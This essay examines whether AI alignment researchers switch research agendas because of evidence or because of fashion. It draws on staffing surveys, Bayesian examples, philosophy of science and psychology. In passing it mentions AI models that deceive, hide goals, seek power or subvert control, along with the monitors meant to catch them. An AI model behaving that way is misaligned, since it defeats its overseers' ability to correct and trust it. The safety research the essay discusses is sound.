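# Evidence or Fashion: Judging Why Alignment Researchers Change Research Agendas

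## Research agendas in AI alignment and why people leave them

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems, including ones far more capable than today's, pursue the aims their designers and users intend. It belongs to the wider field of technical AI safety. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey by the consultancy Arb Research, describes this field as technical work meant to keep future AI systems from having large, unintended bad effects on the world. Alignment includes giving a system the right objective and supervising it once people can no longer check its work directly. In *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI classifies these problems under value learning and scalable oversight, respectively.

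Nobody has a method that settles either problem, and researchers disagree about where to begin. They pursue different research agendas and move between them. A pivot means deliberately moving most of one's effort from one agenda to another, whatever the reasons. Some researchers pivot because they learned something about the old agenda or the new one. Others follow attention, prestige and colleagues. An observer who sees only the move can't easily tell which reason applied, and sometimes the researcher can't either.

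### What an agenda consists of

A research agenda is a sustained line of work with a goal, core assumptions and a set of methods. The goal is the part of the alignment problem its researchers hope to solve. The assumptions are beliefs about AI that have to be true for the work to matter, for instance that dangerous systems will resemble today's language models. The methods might include proofs, training runs and experiments on a model's internals. Most agendas also have a theory of change, the stated chain of steps by which the research is supposed to make AI safer.

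*Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's website, is a useful example of a research agenda. Its goal is to solve concrete, safety-critical problems on the way to artificial general intelligence. Its methods are lightweight tools for working with a model's internals, such as probes (simple classifiers that read a property off the model's internal activity) and steering (pushing that activity in a chosen direction). Researchers check their work against proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models, chosen because success on them would indicate progress towards the real goal. The theory of change is that skill with these tools will let researchers quickly develop monitors and controls, which will lead to practical gains such as detecting a model's hidden goals. The agenda also assumes that partial understanding is useful, so nobody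 has to reverse-engineer the whole network first, though the entry leaves this mostly implicit.

An agenda's theory of change can help explain why a researcher leaves it, because each step can fail separately. Sparse coding, for example, is an approach to interpretability that breaks a model's internal activity into a few components at a time. Arb Research summarises its theory of change in two steps: get a principled decomposition of the activity into basic components, then use those components to identify deception and other misbehaviour. One researcher might come to doubt that the components are basic units of anything, while another might accept the components but doubt that they help anyone catch a deceptive model. These doubts call for different evidence, and a researcher who says which step failed at least gives others something to check.

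An agenda is larger than a project and smaller than a field. A project ends, usually with a paper or a tool. For example, one project within pragmatic interpretability audited language models for hidden objectives. Researchers often drop projects, and they can do so while keeping the goal and assumptions behind them. A field contains agendas that contradict each other. Someone who leaves technical research for AI policy has left more than an agenda, and may still rate the old agenda as highly as before against other technical agendas.

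The boundaries between research agendas are loose. Arb Research used about 70 agendas in its 2025 survey and acknowledged that no single test decides what counts as one. Papers may be grouped because they share techniques or goals, or because of "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Some agendas are tightly organised, like the work on circuits at the AI company Anthropic, while others have no leader and little sense of common purpose. Arb also split and merged categories during the year's work, and described the new list as generally less "charisma-based" than before. If an observer defines agendas by the well-known people in them, a researcher who follows a collaborator will almost always count as having changed agenda, even if their questions and methods stay the same. Some other apparent moves are only relabelling. It is therefore safer to ask what changed in a person's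 goal, assumptions or methods than to compare the labels on their work from year to year.

### Three approaches to alignment

Agent foundations tries to clarify, using philosophy and mathematics, the concepts that a plan for aligning a very powerful AI would need, such as agency, optimisation and decision-making. Its researchers hope to learn what is impossible and what conditions any aligned system must satisfy, and eventually to design systems that stay safe while reflecting on and changing themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on alignment long before most of the field existed, made this its main focus in 2013.

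Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model, rather than its outputs. The more ambitious work aims to reverse-engineer the model's internal algorithm so that people can predict its behaviour in new situations or audit it with high confidence. Pragmatic interpretability has a more immediate goal. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the main tool of sparse coding, is a small network trained to represent a model's internal activations using a few active components. Researchers hope that each component corresponds to a concept people can understand.

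Prosaic alignment is research on systems built with today's methods, motivated by the view that dangerous AI may well come from those methods too. Much of it adjusts a language model's behaviour through further training, often using people's judgements of its answers. Arb Research describes most of this work under the heading "iterative alignment", and its account of the theory of change is largely a list of assumptions: that progress will be smooth, that dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment, and that a model will find it hard to deceive its trainers at the first attempt. Many agent foundations researchers would dispute all three. Researchers who move between these approaches have often changed their minds about what future AI will be like, which can happen without any experiment in the old agenda failing.

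### How researchers are spread

In its survey of the year to 30 November 2025, Arb Research estimated the number of people working on many agendas in full-time equivalents, which count two half-time researchers as one. The selection below covers iterative alignment, three lines of interpretability work, AI control and some small theoretical agendas. The survey gives no figure for agent foundations, so the neighbouring theoretical agendas have to serve as a guide to its size.

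| Line of work | Estimated full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | more than 500, "in some sense" |
| Reverse engineering of models | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding, including SAEs | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| AI control: getting useful work from models that may be trying to subvert it | 5–50 |
| Natural abstractions: a theory of how systems form concepts | 1–10 |
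| Tiling agents: how a system could modify itself and keep its goals | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda: a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | 3 |

These numbers are rough. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and say they are not specialists in most of the topics. One person can appear under several agendas, so the rows can't be added to get a total. The range for pragmatic interpretability is especially doubtful because the catch-all category "other interpretability" has the same range and an identical list of names, which suggests double counting or a copied entry. A commenter also found that the section on one company's work gave invented titles for three real papers, which the survey has since corrected. That error doesn't directly concern staffing, but it is a reason not to rely on any single row. The compilers estimated that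 the field was growing by about 20% a year, so the totals are probably higher now, but this overall rate doesn't show which agendas the newcomers joined.

The broad pattern would hold even if these headcounts were far off. Work that the AI companies need for their current products employs hundreds of people, interpretability employs a good many, and some of the theoretical agendas employ only a handful. Iterative alignment is large because the teams that finish commercial models do it, and most of the industry pays for it. A company would want that work done whether or not it solved the problem of supervising systems smarter than people, so the agendas' sizes don't rank them by merit.

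Paper counts differ from headcounts and change more slowly. In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that it was lowering the priority of sparse autoencoder (SAE) research. Arb Research nevertheless listed 44 outputs under sparse coding for that year's survey and only three under pragmatic interpretability. Papers take months to appear, so some of those 44 must reflect choices made before the announcement. Even so, plainly not everyone left the agenda when this prominent team did.

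### Why a change of agenda is hard to judge

Alignment researchers cannot yet test their methods on the AI systems that worry them most, ones that outstrip their human supervisors across the board, because those systems do not exist. They test on present models instead and argue about whether the results will carry over. They also prepare for different futures. Arb Research classifies the reverse engineering of models as work aimed at the worst case, where models seek power and deceive people from the start, and sparse coding as work aimed at the average case. A method could do well in milder conditions and be useless in the worst ones. The same disappointing experiment may therefore be a good reason for one researcher to leave an agenda and a poor reason for another, depending on which future each was preparing for.

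Researchers have to judge success by proxies, which are much easier to find in some agendas than in others. The alignment researcher John Wentworth explores the consequences in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) through two imagined newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even when its outputs mislead people. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge between them. He gets some toy results, feels that he is making progress and continues, and funders keep paying him. Wentworth argues that when this happens across a field, most people end up on easy problems whether or not those problems matter, because visible progress is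 far easier to measure than the work's effect on humanity's survival.

The example is invented, and Wentworth assumes that most of the field works on problems because they are easy rather than because they matter. A critical reader replied that much of what he complains about is sensible, because people should favour problems they can make progress on. Wentworth allows that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. Whoever is right, Alice left for a reason about the work, which was that she was getting nowhere. But her lack of progress showed little about whether the problem was important, or whether someone with other skills could solve it. Bob got real results, but they also showed little about whether debate would make a powerful AI safe.

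The small size of some agendas makes matters worse, because one departure from a group of three removes a third of the workforce, and everyone nearby will notice. Funding is also concentrated. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, is listed under either name as a backer of at least two dozen of the agendas in the survey, and it also funded the survey. As Open Philanthropy, it published a call for proposals offering $40 million across 21 research areas. Such a list is a social signal, meaning anything that shows what others attend to, reward or work on. The list may reflect careful thought about which areas deserve more people, but applicants can also use it to see which areas offer salaries. A researcher who then moves into one of the 21 areas could be responding to the reasoning behind the list, the salaries or both, and the application would look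 much the same in each case.

Large laboratories have a similar effect, because outsiders can see which lines of work their teams take up and abandon. Their researchers seem to have some freedom to choose what they work on. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything. If so, the work done at a laboratory partly reflects many separate judgements, which makes it more informative than an order from management would be. But colleagues read the same drafts and hear the same talks, so their judgements may be less independent than they look.

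Conversation can also change a researcher's direction without any obvious new fact. Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, described a decade in which he and his research partners would start with a common project and slowly drift apart, often over matters of taste. Then, in the spring of 2025, he gave roughly the same talk he had been giving for a year and had an excited discussion with a colleague that connected with his own research as earlier ones had not. In hindsight, the conversation didn't seem to him very different from those before it. Years of separate work may have prepared both of them to see a connection that was there all along, or they may have been swayed by shared enthusiasm. Demski's account is unusually honest, but it is consistent with both explanations.

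### The two errors

A researcher deciding whether to change agendas can make the mistake of leaving good work because others left, or of staying with bad work because they started it. When people leave good work, the field loses the results they would have produced, and on a small agenda it can lose all of them. The field won't find out what it lost, because an abandoned agenda produces nothing that could show that leaving was a mistake. When people stay with bad work, they put years of skilled effort into something that doesn't make AI safer. This mistake is also hard to see, because the work still produces papers that look like progress.

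Advice to persist with an agenda when it goes out of favour will lead some researchers to stay with it for a decade after the evidence ran out, while advice to change their minds quickly will lead some to switch whenever a famous laboratory does. It is therefore more useful to ask why a researcher changed agenda, and in particular whether they would have done so if the evidence about the work had been different, than to ask whether changing is good or whether alignment researchers do it too much. Two people can drop the same agenda in the same month, one after reading a run of failed experiments and the other after noticing who had stopped working on it, and both may cite the same paper when they announce the decision.

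## What makes a change of agenda evidence-driven

An evidence-driven pivot is a change of agenda that a researcher would not have made if the evidence about the agendas had been different, but would still have made if only the social signals had been different. Suppose a researcher leaves an interpretability agenda for AI control after a run of failed experiments, in a year when control is also gaining money and prestige. Her pivot was evidence-driven if she would have stayed had the experiments succeeded, even with control just as popular, and would have left after the failures even if control had stayed obscure. It was fashion-driven if she would have left even after successful experiments, but would have stayed despite the failures if control had remained obscure. In that case, her decision depended on social signals beyond what they reveal about the agendas' merits.

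| | She would have left even if control had stayed obscure | She would have stayed if control had stayed obscure |
|---|---|---|
| **She would have stayed if the experiments had succeeded** | Evidence-driven | Mixed: it took both |
| **She would have left even if the experiments had succeeded** | Overdetermined: either was enough | Fashion-driven |

In the mixed case, neither the failures nor the popularity alone would have made her switch. This technically counts as fashion-driven switching, because she would have stayed if control had been obscure, but the label omits that she also needed the failures as a reason to switch. In the overdetermined case, either factor alone would have made her switch, so altering only one makes no difference. Altering only one also makes no difference if neither factor mattered, for instance because she was bored or her partner found a job in another city.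 To rule that out, the observer has to alter both at once. If she would still have left, something else made her switch.

Social signals can provide evidence. For example, a researcher may learn something about the agenda from a respected colleague's departure. An observer imagining different social signals should keep that evidence fixed and change only the rest, such as approval, status and the company of colleagues.

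Philosophers have studied a closely related problem about belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines the basing relation as the one that holds between a reason and a belief when a person holds the belief for that reason. Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* illustrates it with two students who have both done exceptionally well in a course and expect an A. Anna expects it because of her marks, while Barry expects it because he hopes it is true. Their evidence is equally good, but Anna's belief is better because she uses the evidence.

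*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes several accounts of what it means to use a reason. On the dispositional account, a belief rests on a reason if the person would be disposed to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason. The definition of an evidence-driven pivot applies much the same idea to a decision, and it has the same trouble with overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, where either the four or the one would hold it up. The middle leg helps support the table, even though the table would stand without it. Kevin McCain's account of basing suggests asking instead whether a set of reasons would sustain the belief without its other causes. A researcher whose move was overdetermined passes that test. Her move falls outside the strict definition of an evidence-driven pivot,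 but it would be unfair to attribute it to fashion, because the evidence would have been enough.

### Three good reasons to leave

A result is disconfirming evidence if it is more likely when the agenda will fail than when it will succeed. Such a result should make the researcher less confident in the agenda. An experiment that would have failed either way, perhaps because of a bug in the code, is not evidence about the agenda. It is often hard to tell which failures are informative.

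A changed paradigm means that the systems or assumptions the agenda was built for have changed. Someone who gives this reason should name the assumption, show that it no longer holds and show that the agenda depended on it. One example is Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to produce AI systems with verifiable safety guarantees. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA reported that it still believed in the vision, but that the pace of frontier AI progress had altered the path. It would stop investing in specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools, and would broaden the tools. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA cancelled a part of the programme for which it had planned an £18 million award. The agency has since described the new focus as a broader mathematical toolkit for assurance, to be demonstrated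 in cybersecurity.

ARIA didn't report a failed experiment, but it didn't need one to justify changing its agenda. Its argument presumably depends on general-purpose models becoming able to do what the specialised ones were for, which outsiders can check. A vaguer reason, such as "AI is moving fast", would be true in almost any year and would justify leaving almost any agenda.

The remaining good reason to change agendas is that another agenda is a better route to the same goal. The old agenda may be as promising as ever, so the case for switching does not depend on its failures. The researcher has to show that the new agenda has a higher marginal value, meaning that one more person would add more there, given who already works on each. This requires evidence about the new agenda, which is often scarce. This is also the easiest of the good reasons to misuse, because a new agenda's problems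 have had less time to appear.

Real explanations often combine all of these. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explains why the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team cites disappointing progress, far more capable models that make it possible to study new questions, and a more promising way to help artificial general intelligence go well. Critics have to assess each claim separately, since the team could be wrong about one and right about the others.

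### A worked example

Suppose a researcher's current agenda has a 0.30 chance of success and the alternative has a 0.20 chance. If success on either would be worth the same and she would contribute equally to both, she should stay with her current agenda.

Then she gets a result that is three times as likely if the agenda is doomed as if it is going to succeed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance of success:

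0.30 × 1 ÷ (0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 3) = 0.30 ÷ 2.40 = 0.125

The agenda now looks worse than the alternative, so leaving is right. A weaker result would have been enough, since anything more than about 1.7 times as likely if the agenda fails than if it succeeds would have lowered the 0.30 to below 0.20.

Without the result, staying is worth 0.30 and moving is worth 0.20, counting a success as 1. Moving becomes attractive only if it brings her a private status reward worth more than 0.10. She may be happier, but her expected contribution to safety has fallen by a third. Money that lets her do more or better research isn't part of this private reward. It raises the alternative's chance of success, so the 0.20 should already include it.

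The same example can illustrate the other two cases in the table. If she gets both the strong result and a status reward of 0.15, either alone would be enough to make her leave, so her move is overdetermined. For the mixed case, suppose the result is only 1.5 times as likely if the agenda fails as if it succeeds. The agenda's chance then falls to about 0.22, still above 0.20. A status reward of 0.05 is now enough to move her, although it could not have closed the original gap of 0.10.

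An evidence-driven pivot can also be a mistake. If she overrates this weaker result and leaves her agenda because of it, without considering status, she has responded to evidence but still chosen the worse agenda.

Disconfirming evidence lowers the old agenda's 0.30 chance of success. A better route is a reason to raise the new agenda's 0.20, perhaps above 0.30, while leaving the old agenda's chance unchanged. A changed paradigm can lower the chance of success or the value of succeeding. For example, a method might still have a 0.30 chance of working on a kind of system that hardly anyone will build, and be worth less than a method with a 0.20 chance of working on the kind people will build. Nobody in alignment has figures this exact, but a researcher explaining a pivot should be able to say which number changed and roughly why.

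### Hard cases

Suppose a researcher reads a widely shared critique of her agenda, finds that it correctly identifies a serious flaw, and drops the agenda. She would not have seen the critique if it had been less popular, so it can look as though social signals caused her to change.

Popularity can bring a critique to a researcher's attention without being her reason for leaving an agenda. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, devised by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in which someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills hot tea and comes to believe that their leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause the belief, but it isn't the person's evidence for it. If the researcher would still have left after reading the same critique in an obscure journal, her pivot was evidence-driven. It may still rest on a skewed sample, because critiques of an unfashionable agenda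 may reach more readers than the replies to them.

A good argument that someone adopts after the decision is harder to judge. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer whose client is accused of eight murders. The lawyer trusts fortune-telling cards, which indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then finds a complicated line of reasoning that correctly shows this. The reasoning alone couldn't have persuaded him, because he badly wants to believe that the murderer of all eight victims has been found, and only his faith in the cards overcomes that wish. Lehrer thought the reasoning could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because he thought the belief wasn't justified if the lawyer held it solely because of the cards.

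A researcher's reason for leaving an agenda can differ from her reason for staying away from it. If she followed the crowd in March and found a good argument in June, her switch was still fashion-driven, but the argument can become her reason for not going back. On Ye's account, as the encyclopedia explains it, a person can acquire a belief first and base it on a good reason later. One way to find out whether this has happened is to ask what she would do if the June argument failed. The argument now matters to her if she would reconsider the old agenda, but it probably doesn't if she would look for another argument.

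A researcher can also follow fashion into the better agenda. Suppose he moves for a status reward of 0.15 and never looks into the new agenda's chance of success, which turns out to be 0.40. Like Barry, he has good evidence available, but it plays no part in his decision. He would make the same move if the chance were 0.20, and he may well leave the better agenda when another becomes popular. His move is still good for the field, and calling it fashion-driven does not imply that he should go back.

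### Cause and justification

The cause of a decision is whatever produced it, while its justification is the case for it on the evidence available at the time. The two can differ because something may explain what a person thinks or does without being the person's own reason. *Epistemic Reasons II* gives the example of Jessie, whose brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion is a reason why she has the beliefs, but she has no reasons of her own for them. Similarly, prestige may explain a change of agenda without being part of the researcher's reasoning.

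The Google DeepMind team attributes its shift to rapid AI progress and to reflection on the field's successes and failures. It adds that the strongest argument for the shift is "now" that the new approach seems impactful. There is nothing wrong with finding a better argument after acting, but an argument that became the strongest one later isn't evidence of what moved the team at the time.

The team also responds to the suspicion that it pivoted to prove itself useful to Google. It says it has a lot of autonomy and believes in the approach, and points out that people outside the AI companies had argued for something similar. Those people had no need to please Google, so their agreement is some evidence that the pivot was justified. It is much weaker evidence about why the team pivoted, because a team could have both a good argument and an employer who liked the conclusion.

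Someone deciding whether to join the new agenda mainly needs to know whether the argument for it is good, and a bad motive for switching wouldn't refute that argument. Why researchers switched matters more to someone who wants to treat the switch itself as evidence. If a team left for the prestige, its departure is weak evidence about the agenda it abandoned.

### Motives hidden from their owner

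Researchers asked why they changed agenda can give sincere but wrong answers. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes rationalisation as acting first and then concocting the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational. People often then adopt those beliefs and desires as their own. *Stranger than Fiction* uses "confabulation" to mean answering a question about oneself without access to the answer and with no intention to deceive.

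The classic evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In another study, students read a passage from a novel with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it increased the impact. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves by picking plausible causes, and that their accounts are accurate when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible. A well-known negative result is a very plausible cause for leaving an agenda, so a researcher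 might sincerely cite it whether or not it influenced the decision.

People seem especially poor at noticing the influence of others. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which people became less likely to help someone in distress as the number of bystanders grew. Participants persistently denied that the other people had affected them, however they were asked. They had an obvious motive to deny leaving a person in trouble because others were watching, but people also underestimated the influence of others on a less embarrassing subject, saving energy. *Normative social influence is underdetected* (2008) reports a survey of 810 Californians whose beliefs about what others did predicted their own energy conservation better than the other beliefs measured, though they rated others' behaviour the least important factor. In a field experiment, information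 about other people's behaviour also changed conduct the most, though people rated it the least motivating.

People may still know something about their own reasons. Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, points out that the shifts in several well-known experiments were small, from about 1% to 13% of the rating scale. He also doubts the usual reading of the stockings study, because an implausible answer may be a reasonable response to an impossible question. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate faces and later showed them some altered ratings as their own. Participants missed the change in nearly 41% of those trials. But when told that some ratings had been altered and asked to recall the originals, they gave the false rating in only 3%.

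The most direct counter-evidence comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which used five studies with 1,144 participants in total to test how well people know what drives their choices. Some participants chose repeatedly between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each. The average correlation between these reports and the weights the researchers estimated from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen every choice, which suggests that they weren't only inferring their reasons from their behaviour.

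These participants made 100 choices in a row with the attributes in front of them, whereas a researcher changes agenda a few times in a career and never sees a colleague's approval listed next to the agenda's technical merits. The findings give some reason to trust researchers when they say which merits they weighed, but less reason to trust them when they say other people had no influence, because people tend to miss that kind of influence.

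Cushman has a more hopeful view of rationalisation. He argues that instincts, habits and social norms often contain useful information, which people can extract by working out what would have made their behaviour sensible. An infant who pulls back from a high edge by instinct can learn that heights are dangerous. A researcher who drifted into a new agenda along with colleagues might later work out what they had collectively noticed. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) objects that Cushman goes too far in claiming that rationalisation is mostly right on average, and argues that its usefulness depends on the domain. Alignment looks like a bad domain for it, because norms become informative when success and failure correct them, and alignment researchers get little of that correction on the problems they care about most.

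Psychologists could detect the effect of position because the stockings were identical and dozens of people chose among them. A researcher's change of agenda happens once, with no comparison group, and often when evidence and fashion both favor the change. It may then be impossible for anyone, including the researcher, to answer the two counterfactual questions. An observer can still check whether the evidence justified leaving, but may have to accept not knowing why the researcher left.

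## When a disappointing result counts against an agenda

A single failed experiment rarely shows that an agenda's central idea is wrong, because the predicted result also depends on other assumptions and on how well the experiment is run. Suppose a team is studying debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. The core assumption of debate is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. The team predicts that people will answer hard questions more accurately after judging a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. This prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, for instance that the rules give an honest debater a fair chance to expose a lie, and on execution, since badly trained debaters or bored judges could spoil the result. If the judges do no better, the fault could lie in the core assumption, an auxiliary assumption or the execution, and the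 result alone doesn't show which.

If a team's core assumptions, auxiliary assumptions and execution are all sound, it will see a certain result. If it doesn't see that result, at least one of the three is unsound, but the team can't tell which from the result alone. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. Gillies applies the argument to Newton's theory and concludes that at least one of the hypotheses must be false, but "we cannot say which one". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls the difficulty "holist" underdetermination, because it arises when nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation.

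Astronomers met the problem twice with Newton's theory of gravitation. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they kept the theory but dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, and they found Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, but no unknown planet turned up to explain it. This time the theory was wrong, and Einstein's replaced it. The two discrepancies looked much alike, and nobody could have told from the orbits alone that one required a new planet and the other a new theory.

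### Telling the failures apart

A disappointing result can reflect a failure in a research agenda's implementation, its method or its core idea. The table applies this distinction to the debate experiment and to three episodes from the history of science.

| What failed | In the debate experiment | In the history of science | A further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Implementation:** the team did the work badly or lacked good enough equipment | The debaters had too little training | Until 1838, astronomers' instruments were too weak to show nearby stars shifting as the earth circles the sun | Use questions on which a debate should obviously help. If judges still don't improve, suspect the execution |
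| **Method:** the core idea may be sound, but this way of using or testing it doesn't work | The rules let a debater dodge awkward questions | Chemists weighed elements that chemical methods could not fully separate | Change the rules and keep the same debaters and questions. If accuracy rises, the old rules were at fault |
| **Core idea:** the central assumption is false | A good liar is as hard to expose as an honest debater | Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Mercury | Try several sets of rules that pass the easy test, with better and better debaters. If liars keep winning, doubt the idea |

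The tests require more resources further down the table, and the last depends on the others because a team can conclude that the core idea failed only by ruling out the alternatives. Someone can always suggest another set of rules, so the team can't be certain. Researchers can still change their minds without certainty, but they need to know how likely the experiment was to fail even if the idea was right.

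Suppose the debate team gives its core idea a 0.50 chance of being right. Its set-up is new, so the experiment has a 0.60 chance of failing even if the idea is right, and a 0.95 chance if the idea is wrong. After a failure, the idea's chance of being right is:

0.50 × 0.60 ÷ (0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39

If the team had first checked its debaters, judges and rules, the chance that the experiment would fail even if the idea was sound might have been only 0.15. The same failure would then have lowered the probability that the idea was sound to about 0.14. Repeating the experiment is a poor substitute for these checks, because ten failures under the same bad rules share a cause and so are little more evidence than one.

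### Lakatos's account of research programmes

If researchers can always blame something other than the core idea, they need a way to tell reasonable persistence from excuses. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), proposed judging a whole series of theories by how it develops.

Lakatos starts from the premise that every theory conflicts with some evidence at every stage of its life. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, it was common knowledge that it couldn't properly explain the moon's motion. Conflict with the facts therefore can't distinguish bad science from good. Instead, he argues, scientists should assess a research programme, a sequence of theories that share a hard core of central claims. The hard core of Newton's programme was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation.

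The hard core alone predicts little about observations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains, Newton's laws predict nothing about the night sky until astronomers add assumptions about the planets' positions and masses. Lakatos calls these auxiliary assumptions the protective belt. When a prediction fails, researchers follow a policy of changing the belt and keeping the core, which Lakatos thinks is rational.

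A good programme also has a plan for improving its theories, which Lakatos calls its positive heuristic. Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed sun, although his own third law ruled out a fixed sun. He then let both bodies move, added more planets, gave them size, and let them pull on one another. He must have known that his early versions were false, so evidence against them wouldn't have surprised him.

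Lakatos keeps this from excusing unlimited stubbornness by requiring changes to the protective belt to be progressive. Each new version of the theory must predict something unexpected that its predecessor didn't, and some of these predictions must come true, though not at every step. Edmond Halley, for instance, used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which appeared decades later. A programme is degenerating if its changes yield no new predictions, or only ones that fail. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose supporters in his view explained each failed forecast after the event. Once a programme stops predicting new facts, researchers may have to give up its hard core.

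Suppose the debate team blames its failure on badly trained debaters. If the team predicts that better training will help judges on a new set of questions, and the prediction succeeds, the result supports that explanation. If the team instead gives a different explanation after each failure and never makes a prediction that succeeds, the agenda is degenerating, even if each explanation is plausible.

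Mathematical agendas often make no predictions about experiments, but Lakatos had a way to criticise them too. He accused the philosopher Rudolf Carnap of setting out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories and ending up with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Carnap kept solving problems, so the work seemed productive to those doing it, but his own earlier attempts had created more and more of those problems. Lakatos accepted that a programme could solve a different problem from the one it started with, provided the new problem was at least as interesting. Many alignment agendas have a theory of change, so a critic can ask whether this year's problems are closer to its goal than last year's or only follow from them.

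### A programme that took a century

Lakatos's account works best when people have plenty of time. In 1815 the physician William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measured weights were not, and his followers blamed impure samples. They improved the methods of purification, but some weights still were not whole numbers. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that the theory had no foundation. Jean Marignac accepted that Stas's experiments were exact but replied that imperfect methods might still explain the differences from whole numbers.

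Marignac was closer to the truth. Both sides had assumed that chemical methods could separate any two pure elements. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school showed that some atoms differ in weight but behave identically in chemical reactions, so separating them requires physical methods. Frederick Soddy, who helped work this out, compared the chemists' careful measurements to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty.

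Lakatos concludes that there was never a rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme. This doesn't show that Stas was wrong to leave it, though hindsight makes his choice look worse. The decisive discovery was a by-product of a distant research programme, so a chemist who had stayed with Prout's programme in 1860 could have spent a whole career on purification without reaching it. Lakatos also admits that he tidied up the history. Prout himself denied that any anomalies existed and claimed that chlorine's atomic weight was exactly 36.

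### Feyerabend's objection

Lakatos's friend and critic Paul Feyerabend objected in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970) that such a standard has practical force only if it comes with a time limit. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to begin a long advance, so without a limit nobody knows when to apply the standard. But the old complaint against hasty rejection applies to any limit, because a researcher who was right to wait five years can ask why waiting six would be wrong. Feyerabend concluded that Lakatos was keeping his standards only as a "verbal ornament".

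One of Lakatos's own verdicts illustrates the danger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he helped Peter Urbach with a 1974 paper arguing that the programme explaining group differences in tested intelligence by environmental causes was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported massive differences in test scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and this put the environmental programme ahead.

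Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do about it. He thought a researcher could rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival had overtaken it, as long as they were honest about its poor record and low odds of success.

This is a sensible rule for individuals, but Lakatos also said that journal editors should refuse papers from degenerating programmes and that research foundations should refuse to fund them. Researchers are then free to continue, but mostly in private and without pay. Funders still need to know when to stop, which is the question Feyerabend asked. According to the encyclopedia, Lakatos's surviving letters to him contain no developed answer, and the problem is still open.

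Researchers can set a limit in advance, for example by writing down which results they expect within two years and what they will do if those results don't appear. The deadline will be somewhat arbitrary, and good agendas will sometimes miss it. But researchers will find it harder to invent a new excuse after each failure, and others will be able to check whether the predicted results appeared.

### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

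Lakatos and Feyerabend argued about when a poor record should lead people to leave a programme. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan separated that question from whether to believe the programme's theories. For Laudan, accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, and scientists should accept the one whose tradition has solved the most important problems so far. Pursuing a theory means working on it, and he thought it rational to pursue one whose tradition is currently making faster progress than its rivals. A young tradition can have few achievements and still be progressing quickly, so a scientist may sensibly work on one theory while accepting another.

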